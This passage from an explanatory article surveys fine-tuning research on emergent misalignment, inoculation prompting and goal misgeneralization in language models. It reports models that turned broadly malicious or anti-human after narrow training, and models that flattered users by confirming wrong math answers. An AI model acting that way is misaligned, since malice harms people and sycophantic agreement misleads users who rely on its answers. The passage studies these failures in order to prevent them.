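The charter has seven rules for choosing crews, but the fine-tuning cases required only five of them, so the examples also failed to distinguish "follow these five rules" from "follow the charter." When every example showed the charter's choice, GLM-4.5-Air learned the five rules almost perfectly even without the charter documents. It applied the other two in 19% of cases without the documents and 53% with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%.

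Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, in one invented world. Baines and colleagues used public midtraining methods, and they expect that leading AI companies have better ones.

### Changing what the same examples teach

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became hostile in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The training examples fit both a narrow disposition to write insecure code and a broad disposition to be malicious. This differs from the maze because nobody would normally want the narrow disposition either, and it counts as the intended goal here only because the researchers chose to teach it.

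Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Inoculation Prompting* and found that harmless training data can also cause it. When they fine-tuned a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it became misaligned more broadly. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

They then showed that adding one sentence to the training examples can change which habits a model learns. In their simplest demonstration, they rewrote the answers to math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. Next, they trained on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction for the test. This model replied in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead,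 the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removed it after training. On all three data sets, the models still learned the narrow behavior but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not.

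Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Similarly, in latent policy gradients, a new feature gains less value if the object already has a feature that the agent values. To test their explanation, Tan and colleagues taught a model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it. However, some of the broad disposition can survive, and an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers during testing.

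Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a case closer to the maze with α at zero. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The example replies praised the user and then solved the problem. Because the user's answer was always right, a model could learn either to agree with correct solutions or to agree with users. In the test, the ordinary model often confirmed wrong solutions.

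Most training instructions stating that the user was correct made the model agree with wrong solutions less often, but they usually lowered its accuracy slightly. Warning the ordinary model at test time that the user might be wrong helped only slightly, even with the best of seven warnings. The wording of the training instruction also mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

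They also trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. They reversed this pattern in the test data. Including an instruction during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the misleading pattern otherwise caused.

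A designer has to know about the pattern to write such an instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that vaguer instructions worked less well for the reviews, and that instructions naming the wrong concept worked much worse. The general instruction about malice is more encouraging because it worked for three quite different data sets, but the designer still has to guess what kind of disposition the model might learn.

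### What is harder to measure than in a maze

Unlike the mouse's network, which starts with random parameters, a language model starts its later training with strong tendencies from pretraining. When two dispositions fit the new examples equally well, one may therefore be much more likely than the other. The control groups in the crew experiment were given no text about charters or dispatchers. After training on the same ambiguous cases, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 37% of the time and Gemma 3 4B only about 10%.

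Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found more direct evidence of this. A model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule in one case of narrow fine-tuning, hoping to find a model that fit the examples equally well but was less broadly misaligned, and found no strong example. Earlier training similarly influenced the agents that kept valuing features of their first object, but their history consisted of one or two objects and was fully known.

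Nobody can list all the prompts that a language model might receive, and developers don't get to choose α. A developer with a million training conversations usually can't say in how many of them honesty and flattery would receive different scores. The case missing from the training data may be as simple as an expression with no unknowns.

Optimal policies are also unavailable for language models. In a maze, they can be found by computing shortest paths, but for an essay or a long conversation, nobody can compute the best possible reply or the highest score a grader would give.

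The proxy is also harder to measure in language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a reward function to score corner-seeking, but flattery and malice have no such function, so researchers count how often a model confirms wrong answers or assess its replies for signs of ill intent. The crew experiment avoids these problems because a program can work out which crew a model with each motive would choose, but few tasks people give language models come with such a program.
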